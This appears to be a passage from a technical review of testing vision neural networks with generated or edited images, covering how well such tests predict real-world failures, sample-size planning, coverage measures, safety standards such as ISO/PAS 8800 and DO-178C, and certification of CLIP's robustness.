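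Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean the rates match. If three networks score 50, 60 and 70 on generated images and 20, 25 and 30 on photographs, the correlation is exactly 1. The 40 networks also ranged from small, old designs to large, recent ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Rankings are likely to be less reliable when a developer is choosing between two similar versions of one network.

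Images that look more real did not always make better tests. The smaller generator's fog had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 163.3, compared with 182.8 for the physical simulation's, where lower means closer to real images. But the simulation better predicted how the networks ranked on real fog. Realism scores such as RBT4DNN's therefore can't replace comparing failures on generated images with failures on real ones.

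Loiseau and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to SeFaR's edits. They used a diffusion model to insert objects that Cityscapes has no category for, such as elephants and bathtubs, into street photographs. They measured each network's uncertainty about the labels of these objects and of unexpected objects in real photographs, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 across networks. As a control, they also inserted ordinary cars, and the networks responded to these much as they did to real cars. This result is encouraging for edits that replace one vehicle, because editing alone did not make the networks treat a familiar object as unusual.

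The networks' scores for detecting the unexpected objects in generated images correlated at around 0.8 with their scores on real photographs when the researchers used 656 generated images they had picked by hand. The correlations were somewhat lower for all 23,040 images because the full set included faulty ones.

### An average can hide a mismatch

Agreement averaged over many conditions doesn't guarantee agreement on any one of them. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares segmentation networks' scores on ACDC with their scores on images altered by formulas for noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The average score over all the formulas correlates very strongly with the ACDC score. The score for snow alone also correlates strongly, though less so, while the scores for brightness and fog correlate weakly.

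Part of the mismatch may come from the comparison itself, because ACDC mixes fog with night, rain and snow, and performance on simulated fog need not predict performance at night. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) similarly finds, using the same kinds of image, that the averages correlate highly but the synthetic effects miss some important real ones. Neither comparison uses diffusion models, but both give a reason to validate a feature such as green paint separately, even if a generator has done well on average over twenty other features.

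### The rates themselves

*CNS-Bench*, the benchmark of gradual changes, trained a classifier on OOD-CV, a dataset of photographs sorted by the difficulty they contain, such as bad weather. It then tested the classifier on OOD-CV's real weather photographs and on generated images of the same kinds of object in bad weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% until the weather was fairly severe, then fell, most of all in fog. It remained higher than on the real photographs, so a tester who relied on the generated images would have underestimated the failure rate.

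The researchers suspect that the real photographs were harder for reasons besides weather, including image quality, size and noise. If so, the generated images may measure the effect of snow alone quite well but give the wrong failure rate for a camera in a real snowstorm, where those other problems are also present.

Failure rates also depend on which generated images the tester keeps. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. These were easier than real photographs for a version of CLIP, which correctly recognised 94 to 96% of them, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs and 66.9% of those in ObjectNet, for which workers photographed objects in varied settings.

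The researchers then kept only the images that all four chosen networks got wrong, and had people remove faulty images. On the remaining 4,835 images, a smaller version of CLIP scored 21.9%, compared with 54.9% on ObjectNet. Scores on images from the same generator can therefore range from nearly perfect to very low, depending on how the images are selected.

Selecting images that networks fail on can also distort how networks rank. This smaller CLIP beat a ResNet101 version by 12 points on ObjectNet, but the two were level on ImageNet-D. Three of the four networks used to select ImageNet-D's images were versions of CLIP, so the selection may have lowered some CLIP versions' scores more than others'. The two datasets also vary different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that generated images rank networks badly. Even so, a tester should compare networks on images chosen without reference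 to any network's failures.

To confirm LANCE's finding that the breed of dog affects how well a model recognizes dog sleds, someone would have to collect photographs of sleds pulled by different breeds.

### What retraining shows

Retraining gives indirect evidence about whether failures on generated images predict failures on real ones. If a network is retrained on generated images of green vehicles and then fails less often behind real green vehicles, the generated images must have contained something useful about real driving. Improvement only on other generated images does not support transfer to real ones, because the network may just have learned to cope with the generator's style.

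| Experiment | Result on generated or simulated images | Result on real images | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DILLEMA, object classifier | 52.27% improvement | 20.19% improvement on ImageNet | None |
| DILLEMA, driving | 72.45% to 80.32% on edited images; 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals | None, because the originals are simulated | None |
| ImageNet-D | 8.6% to 27.86% | 21.51% to 26.12% on ObjectNet | 24.78% on ObjectNet with extra photographs instead |
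| CNS-Bench | – | 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R; 80.15% to 78.11% on ImageNet | None |
| Detecting unexpected objects | – | 78.4% to 84.8% | 85.3% with pasted cut-outs instead |

Baresi and colleagues report that DILLEMA gave a 20.19% improvement on the original test images. This can't mean percentage points of accuracy, because the classifier had misclassified only 5.26% of those images. It may mean a fifth fewer errors, for an error rate of about 4.2%. The test images are real photographs, but they don't show the changes that DILLEMA made, such as new weather or colours. A better score on them suggests that the extra training helped in general, but it doesn't suggest that the classifier would have failed on real snowy scenes as it did on generated ones.

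In the driving experiment, the share of pedestrian pixels labelled correctly in edited images rose from 38% to 62% after retraining. Pedestrians are the most important category, but the original and edited images are all synthetic, so this gain is no evidence that the model got better at labelling pedestrians in photographs.

ImageNet-D has the most informative comparison. Retraining with generated images raised accuracy on real ObjectNet photographs by 4.61 points, while retraining with extra ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.27, so using generated images instead of photographs added only 1.34 points. On ImageNet-D's own generated test images, the same difference was 17.46 points. Most of what the network gained from the generated images therefore did not carry over to real ones.

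In the CNS-Bench experiment, the generated changes and the real test images are more alike. Eight of the benchmark's 14 changes are styles such as painting, sculpture and plush toys, and ImageNet-R consists of real images of such things. The gain of about ten points therefore comes closer to showing that training on generated versions of a concept helps a network recognize real ones. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two points, and the experiment had no comparison group to show how much of the gain would have come from further training of any kind.

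A gain on real images from training on generated ones can also have little to do with realism. Loiseau and colleagues trained a detector of unexpected objects on their edited street scenes, and its average precision on real photographs rose by 6.4 points. An older method that pastes cut-out objects into the scene did slightly better. Crude collages are good training material, even though nobody would use a network's failures on them to predict its failures on the road.

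The same reasoning applies to methods that begin with a simulator. Mozumder and colleagues cite work by Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, who retrain networks with simulated images enhanced by a GAN, and by Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella, who use diffusion models to vary the surroundings in driving tests. A gain or failure in either setting is evidence about real roads only if someone repeats the measurement on photographs.

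### Why generated and real failures can differ

Image generators leave traces unrelated to the requested feature. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes a detector that recognises generated images by unusual statistics in small patches. The real images it wrongly rated as most suspicious included a painting and photographs affected by compression, poor focus or monochrome film. If such statistics cause a driving network to fail on images of cars edited to be green, the network might also fail on a blurred photograph of a black car but work well behind a real green car.

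Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that people still recognised most of DILLEMA's images correctly. That shows the object is still there, but doesn't rule out traces that affect only the network. People also vary in how well they spot visible faults. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements of 450 generated and 149 real images. Accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kind of fault and how long people looked.

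The way a generator depicts an object by default can affect a classifier's accuracy, even when the images have no visible fault. Before adding weather or styles, CNS-Bench generated plain pictures of 100 kinds of object, and a classifier got 68% right. Adjusting the generator to imitate ImageNet's pictures of those objects raised the figure to 74%. The six-point difference came from the generator's default depictions, not from any difficulty added deliberately.

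Rare scenes are a harder problem, because a generator can only draw what it learned from its training images. The increase from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian streets between the two versions of Stable Diffusion fits this explanation, although the versions differ in other ways too. An editor trained on few photographs of Martian dust may draw a desert storm from Earth instead, in which case the network's 2.4% failure rate would be for the wrong kind of dust.

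At dusk, a camera may amplify a weak signal, which makes the image noisier, and it may blur a moving vehicle or smear a headlight across the lens. A request to paint the car green doesn't include these effects. If they make the task harder, generated tests will understate the failure rate, as they may have done in the comparison with OOD-CV. A tester can add the camera's measured noise and compression to the edited images, but has to add them to the unedited images too, or the two sets will differ in more than the requested edit.

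### How to test one feature on real photographs

The driving network in the SeFaR tests learned from simulated images, so the first validation can be done in the simulator, without a camera. A tester can change the vehicle's colour there, render the same scene again and compare the result with the edited image. If the network brakes for the simulator's green car but accelerates towards the edited one, the editing model probably caused the failure.

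If a network is meant for a real car, the predictions need to be checked on photographs. Before taking them, the tester should choose the features to study and write down the failure rate that the generated tests predict for each. Some should be features that seemed harmless, because a study of only harmful ones can't show whether the tests distinguish harmful features from harmless ones. To check whether the tests rank the features correctly by failure rate, four features is a sensible minimum, since a random guess would rank three correctly one time in six but four only one time in 24.

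To test green paint, the team could park a grey car eight meters ahead in the camera's lane on a closed road, photograph it, cover it with green film and photograph it again. The position and light should stay the same. Replacing the grey car with an identical green one, parked on the same marks, would be quicker than applying film. The team repeats this at many sites, then asks the editing model to turn the car green in each photograph of a grey car. Each site then has three images, showing a real grey car, a real green car and an edited green car.

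Each pair of photographs has four possible results, but only two of them affect the difference between the failure rates. If b pairs fail only with the green car, c pairs fail only with the grey car, and there are n pairs in all,

D = (b − c) / n.

To plan the study, let δ be the difference that the team wants to detect and ψ ("psi") the expected share of pairs in which exactly one photograph fails. A standard formula for the number of pairs is

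n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Suppose the network fails only with the green car at 12% of sites and only with the grey car at 2%. Then δ is 0.10, ψ is 0.14, and

n = (1.96 × 0.374 + 0.84 × 0.361)² / 0.01 = 107.4,

so the team needs 108 pairs. If the results are less consistent, with 20% of sites failing only with green and 10% only with grey, the difference is still 10 points but the number rises to about 230.

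These numbers assume one pair per site. If the team takes three pairs at each site and results from the same site have a correlation of 0.5, it needs twice as many pairs (216 instead of 108) but visits only 72 sites instead of 108. Testing four features with a stricter threshold for each (1.25% instead of 5%) raises the requirement from 108 pairs to 154 per feature.

With 108 pairs and a measured difference of 10 points, the margin of error is 6.8 points. The study could show that real green paint does harm, and that the harm is far below the 40 points the edited images suggest. A measured difference of zero would be less conclusive, because the real difference could still be as large as about 7 points.

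A more practical check is to measure how often failures on the edited images also occur on real photographs. Suppose the network fails on the edited green car at 40 sites, and on the real green car at 12 of those. The rate is then 30%, give or take 14 percentage points. Developers could use it to decide how many generated failures to investigate before paying for more photographs.

Some features, such as a dust storm on Mars, can't be staged for a photograph. A rover team could instead blow dust across a test yard, photograph the rocks before and during, and check whether adding dust to the "before" photographs with the editing model causes the same failures as the real dust. Agreement would suggest that the model simulates dust on Earth well enough for this test, but Martian light and finer dust could still change the result.

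## What the results support in a safety argument

Before a car with a perception DNN goes on the road, its developer has to write a safety argument, a document that explains why the system is safe enough and links each claim to evidence. The developer of the driving network might want to make three claims about the vehicle-in-front rule:

- The network has a fault that makes it accelerate towards some green vehicles.
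- The team has tested the network against the rule.
- On real roads, the network breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of the situations where it applies.

Generated images are most useful for finding faults in a vision model. They can also show that the team tested a requirement, provided the team states in the safety argument which scenes the tests covered. They can't establish how often the model fails on real roads without data from those roads.

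### One valid image is enough to show a fault

A single image can show that a network breaks a requirement, no matter how rare the scene is or how the tester found it. A reviewer only has to confirm that the image is valid. RBT4DNN's tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements about digits, faces and driving, but all the reviewed failures for S3, the green-light rule, were false alarms.

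Examining failures can also reveal a possible cause that nobody planned to test. Mozumder and colleagues compared small samples of faces on which the eyeglasses classifier had passed and failed, and noticed that gender might be a factor. The samples are too small to establish this, but they give the developer a reason to generate matched images of men and women wearing glasses and compare the failure rates.

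If the developer retrains the network on the failing images, those images can no longer show whether the repair worked. The network may have learned to handle those particular green cars and still fail on others. New seed images, preferably edited with a different model, make a fairer test.

### From a test result to a rate on the road

To estimate how often a network fails in service, the developer has to weight each failure rate by how often the situation occurs:

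rate on the road = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of real situations that belong to category i, and rᵢ is the network's failure rate in those situations. The categories must not overlap, or a green truck would be counted both as a green vehicle and as a truck. In the table, the failure rates for green and blue vehicles are rounded from SeFaR's, and the shares are invented.

| Vehicle close ahead | Share of situations | Failure rate | Contribution |
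|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Blue | 8% | 11% | 0.9 points |
| Any other colour | 90% | Unknown | Unknown |

Blue vehicles contribute slightly more failures than green ones, although the network is much more likely to fail behind a green vehicle. The other vehicles, in the last row, could matter more than either group. If the network fails behind only 1% of them, they add another 0.9 points. SeFaR can't measure that failure rate, because it starts from images on which the network passes.

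RBT4DNN's new scenes are a better source for the last row, since nobody selected them for passing. The network broke the vehicle-in-front rule on more than 10% of them. But the generator imitates one simulated town, and the mix of scenes on a real road may be quite different.

Selecting seed images that pass also affects the failure rate for green vehicles. If the network passes on 90% of ordinary scenes and fails on 39.7% of those after the vehicle turns green, those failures make up 35.7% of all scenes. With a green vehicle, the network could fail on anywhere from none to all of the other 10%, where it was already failing, so the failure rate across all scenes could be between 35.7% and 45.7%.

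All of this assumes that failures on generated images match failures on real ones. If the network fails behind only 12% of real green vehicles, their contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.24 points.

The shares also have to measure how often a green vehicle is within 10 meters ahead in the same lane. Vehicle registrations only show how many cars are green, and in a city with green buses, a car may spend a lot of time behind one. Recordings from a fleet of cars could supply these shares, but only for the areas and seasons in which the cars drove.

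The result is also a share of only the situations the rule covers. If a vehicle is that close for 5% of driving time, 0.8 percentage points corresponds to 0.04% of driving time.

### What zero failures in 1,000 tests means

In the RBT4DNN experiments, the network had no failures on two of the seven driving requirements. This doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

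(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.30%. A network that fails on 0.3% of images would have no failures in about one run in 20. If all 10,000 images from the ten runs of each test were independent, the limit would be 0.03%.

Only valid images count towards this limit. If 65% of the images match the precondition, the lowest rate for a driving requirement, 10,000 images contain 6,500 valid ones and the limit rises to 0.046%. It rises further when tests share seed images, as SeFaR's do.

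The limit also applies only to scenes from that generator. Suppose that its images represent 99% of real situations well, and that the other 1% involve things it never draws, such as snow. The tests limit the failure rate to 0.03% in the first group but say nothing about the second, where the network might fail every time. The failure rate on the road could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.03%.

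More images would hardly lower the upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million images without a failure. DILLEMA's driving images took 8.6 seconds each, and at that speed one processor would need about 300 days. A company could spread the work over many processors, but the limit would still be about 1% because of the missing scenes.

### Counting combinations

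A developer who claims to have tested the vehicle-in-front rule should also show that the images were varied. A thousand pictures of a black sedan at noon would be a poor test, even though they all satisfy the precondition.

Suppose the developer wants to vary four types of vehicle, six colours, five kinds of weather and four times of day. There are 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 480 combinations. Covering all 134 pairs of values, such as "green and truck" or "truck and rain", takes far fewer tests because each image contains six pairs. Including each colour in each kind of weather takes at least 30 tests, and 30 are enough to cover every pair if the tester chooses the vehicle types and times of day carefully.

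Software testers call this combinatorial interaction testing. They use it because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains, most failures in ordinary software involve only a few interacting parameters. A fatal crash cited in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for testing pairs. Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky, and a tester who varied the trailer's colour and the sky separately might have missed that failure.

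Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss failures that depend on three or more values. If a network fails only behind a green truck in rain at dusk, a set of 30 different combinations has about a one in 16 chance of including that one (30/480). Covering every group of three values takes at least 120 tests.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset. If the test images contain 120 of the 134 pairs, pairwise coverage is about 90%. The tester first has to divide continuous properties into categories, and this can hide failures. A network that fails only when the sun is just above the horizon could pass every "morning" test if all the morning images are set at ten o'clock.

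One image per combination is also too few for a neural network. If the network fails on 40% of images with a certain pair of features, the tester needs six such images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on 2.4%, as the Mars network did in dust storms, the tester needs 124. With 124 images for each of the 30 combinations, the test set grows to 3,720 images.

### Letting a model measure coverage

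Counting combinations requires a label for every image. Mavridou and colleagues propose using a VLM to measure coverage without labels, as part of SemaLens. The VLM compares each image with a phrase, such as "a road at dusk", and the image covers that feature if

cos(E(x), E(f)) > τ,

where E(x) and E(f) are the VLM's lists of numbers for the image and the phrase, and τ ("tau") is a threshold that the tester sets. If 40 of 1,000 images pass the threshold for dusk and none pass it for snow, the tester knows that the set needs snow. The phrases can come from the operational design domain.

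In a second version, the tester translates the tested network's internal representation of each image into the VLM's representation and measures coverage from the result. This could reveal that the network barely represents dusk even though the images show it. Both versions are proposals without published measurements. A VLM might also count a black truck under a green traffic light as a green truck, because a high score doesn't show which object is green.

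Dola and colleagues avoid named features altogether. Their tool, CIT4DNN, uses a variational autoencoder, a generator that represents each image by a short list of numbers. The developer trains it so that each number roughly follows a bell curve. CIT4DNN then works as follows:

1. It divides the range of each number into intervals that are equally likely under the bell curve.
2. It builds a table of combinations that includes every pair or every group of three intervals at least once.
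3. It picks a point that fits each row of the table, and the generator turns that point into an image.

For example, suppose two numbers control the slant and thickness of a handwritten zero, and each has ten intervals. Ten images can cover every interval once, but covering every pair of slant and thickness intervals takes 100. In one of the paper's examples, nine numbers control each digit, with 20 intervals per number. Without further restrictions, covering every three-way combination of intervals takes at least 20³ = 8,000 images.

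CIT4DNN can also look for rare images, which lie much closer to or farther from the center of this space than most images do. In the digit example, Dola and colleagues restrict the search to a region that contains about one in 10,000 images. They report that CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many faults as Sinvad, an older generator-based method, and ran 90 times faster.

They also report nine times as much coverage, but on the kind of measure that CIT4DNN is designed to maximize. Its 100% coverage means that the images include every required combination of intervals, but they may not include every kind of scene a car will encounter. According to *TEASMA* (2023), a coverage measure of this kind works only for images that resemble the generator's training data. If that data contains no snow, neither do the intervals, so a tester can reach full coverage without testing the model on snow.

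Rare images may not be difficult for the model. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for searching for rare images instead of the model's weaknesses. Mozumder and colleagues add that such generators can't target a precondition, such as a vehicle close ahead, so many of the images would not meet it.

SemaLens can measure only features that someone has put into words, and CIT4DNN can measure only variation that its generator has learned. Neither score would fall if a kind of scene were missing from both the list of phrases and the training data.

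### From one frame to a moving car

The vehicle-in-front rule applies to a single image, but a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. One wrong output may do no harm. For example, if the network outputs an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared for one frame, the car gains 0.2 meters per second, less than half a mile per hour, before the next frame can correct it.

Whether the error persists from frame to frame matters more. Suppose the network fails on 40% of frames that show a green vehicle. If the errors are independent, ten frames in a row will all fail about once in 10,000 tries (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). But if the network fails on every frame of some green vehicles and on no frames of the others, 40% of green vehicles will cause ten failures in a row. SeFaR's failure rate is compatible with both cases, because SeFaR tests separate images instead of following a vehicle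 over time.

The time available depends on speed and distance. Suppose a car travelling at 8 meters per second (18 mph) is 8 meters behind a stopped vehicle. If it brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs

8² / (2 × 6) = 5.3 meters

to stop. The remaining 2.7 meters last a third of a second, or about three frames. A network that holds its speed for longer than that will cause a crash without breaking the vehicle-in-front rule on any frame.

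Other parts of the car can correct the network's error or make it worse. Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, so it can fill in a vehicle that the network briefly misses. But in the Tempe crash, each time the woman's label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept mispredicting her path.

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Paint colour, for example, should make little difference to radar. If the camera network misses 40% of green trucks, the radar misses 1%, and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same truck in 0.4% of cases. Dust can impair both a camera and lidar, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate how often both fail in a dust storm.

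To test these effects, a developer needs a scene that responds to the car's actions, as in a driving simulator. A generative world model, which produces each frame from the previous frames and the car's actions, could also provide one if it kept distances and speeds correct throughout.

### Where generated images fit in safety standards

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers the risk that shortcomings in an AI system's output make the whole vehicle behave unsafely. Its final draft has separate sections on testing the AI component, integrating the AI system, and validating its safety. Tests such as SeFaR's are component tests, so a developer also needs evidence about the rest of the system.

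The draft has a section on virtual and physical testing, but the specification doesn't supply an argument for using generated images. ISO states that the specification provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Image generators, editing models and the VLMs that check preconditions are all such tools, so the developer has to justify them in the safety argument, for example by reporting how many failures were false alarms and how closely the results match those on photographs.

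ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a camera network misjudging an unusual vehicle. Mozumder and colleagues cite its 2019 edition on the difficulty of validating a system across all relevant scenarios. The standard distinguishes known scenarios from unknown ones, and hazardous scenarios from harmless ones. In these terms, SeFaR's discovery of teal turned an unknown and possibly hazardous scenario into a known one that the developer can investigate, but it doesn't show how many unknown scenarios remain.

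In aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. Developers following it have to trace tests to requirements, and RBT4DNN suits this because each set of images comes from the text of one requirement. For the vehicle-in-front rule, a traceable record would include:

- the wording of the rule and the law behind it
- the versions of the generator, the editing model and the network under test
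- the number of images, and how many of them reviewers or classifiers judged valid
- the combinations of features that the valid images cover
- every failure, and whether reviewers judged it genuine, false or disputed

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the program's code the tests run. This measure works poorly for neural networks, which apply much the same calculations to every image, so one picture of an empty road may run nearly all the code. DeepXplore, an early testing tool, counts activated neurons instead. Mozumder and colleagues object that tests designed to activate neurons may not correspond to meaningful changes in the scene.

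Mavridou and colleagues note that DO-178 was not designed for neural networks, although it remains the baseline for the conventional software around them. In 2025, they wrote that guidance was still emerging from SAE's G-34 working group, which develops certification methods for AI in aviation. Until a regulator accepts a method for the network itself, traceable tests can show that a team checked each requirement but can't by themselves show that the network is ready for certification.

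### Testing and proof

Even a well-documented set of tests is not a proof. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague et al., 2026) extends robustness proofs from small pixel changes to changes that a person can describe in words. The method works with CLIP, which represents each image and caption as a list of numbers (a vector) scaled to length 1, and labels an image with the caption whose vector best matches the image's own.

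Suppose CLIP has to decide whether a photograph shows a truck or a bus, and the tester wants to know whether green paint could change the answer. The tester describes the change with two captions, "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a green truck". The two lists of numbers for these captions define a plane. The method splits the image's list into a part that lies in this plane and a remainder, z⊥, then rotates only the part in the plane:

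γ(φ) = r(cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, r is the length of the part that lies in it, and the angle φ ("phi") represents the strength of the change. As φ grows, the image's numbers move from "truck" towards "green truck". The lead of the label "truck" over "bus" is then

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where the computer can calculate A, B and C from the image and the captions. The answer can change only where the lead is zero, and ordinary trigonometry gives those angles exactly. For example, if A is 0.06, B is −0.08 and C is 0.02, the lead starts at 0.08 and first reaches zero at 48 degrees. The label is certain to stay the same at every angle from zero up to that point, without any sampling.

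In one of the paper's examples, the model labels a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, correctly until the change towards "triangular" is 77% complete, then labels it "samosa". Yang and colleagues call their method the first to certify this kind of robustness in VLMs without extra data for each change. Earlier methods needed a generator trained on examples of the change.

The proof covers only a path through CLIP's numbers, and a photograph of the truck after someone had actually painted it green might have numbers that lie off this path. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a margin δ ("delta"), the farthest an image's numbers may be from the path. The label is still certain if its lead over each other label is greater than δ times the distance between the two labels' lists of numbers. With a lead of 0.08 and a distance of 0.5, the proof holds for any δ below 0.16.

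However, the user has to choose δ. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values because measuring the true mismatch would have required further annotation. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true mismatch is larger than the chosen δ, but with a larger δ the method can certify less of the path.

The researchers also compared the certified path with one fitted to real photographs, measuring the share of each path on which the label stayed the same. For the colour of cars, the shares differed by an average of 11.3 percentage points when the tester supplied only captions, and by 6.2 points with a reference photograph. An older method that draws a straight line between two images was off by 32.8 points. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the new method was off by about 27 points even with a reference photograph.

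These comparisons are not fully independent, because the VLM itself put the photographs in order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real sequences can contain unintended changes and generated ones can contain artifacts. They also note that a difference of zero may only mean that the label never changed on the photographs, in which case it is little evidence of whether the method can find the point where a label does change.

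The method can't certify the driving network, because that network calculates steering and acceleration directly and doesn't compare an image with captions. It might suit the NASA rover's monitor, which treats "on path" as true when CLIP's score is above 0.4. That score also follows a formula of the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C as the image's numbers move towards "a dusty path", so a developer could calculate exactly where it falls below 0.4. The developer would still need photographs of the rover's path in real dust to find out how far the photographs' numbers are from the calculated ones.
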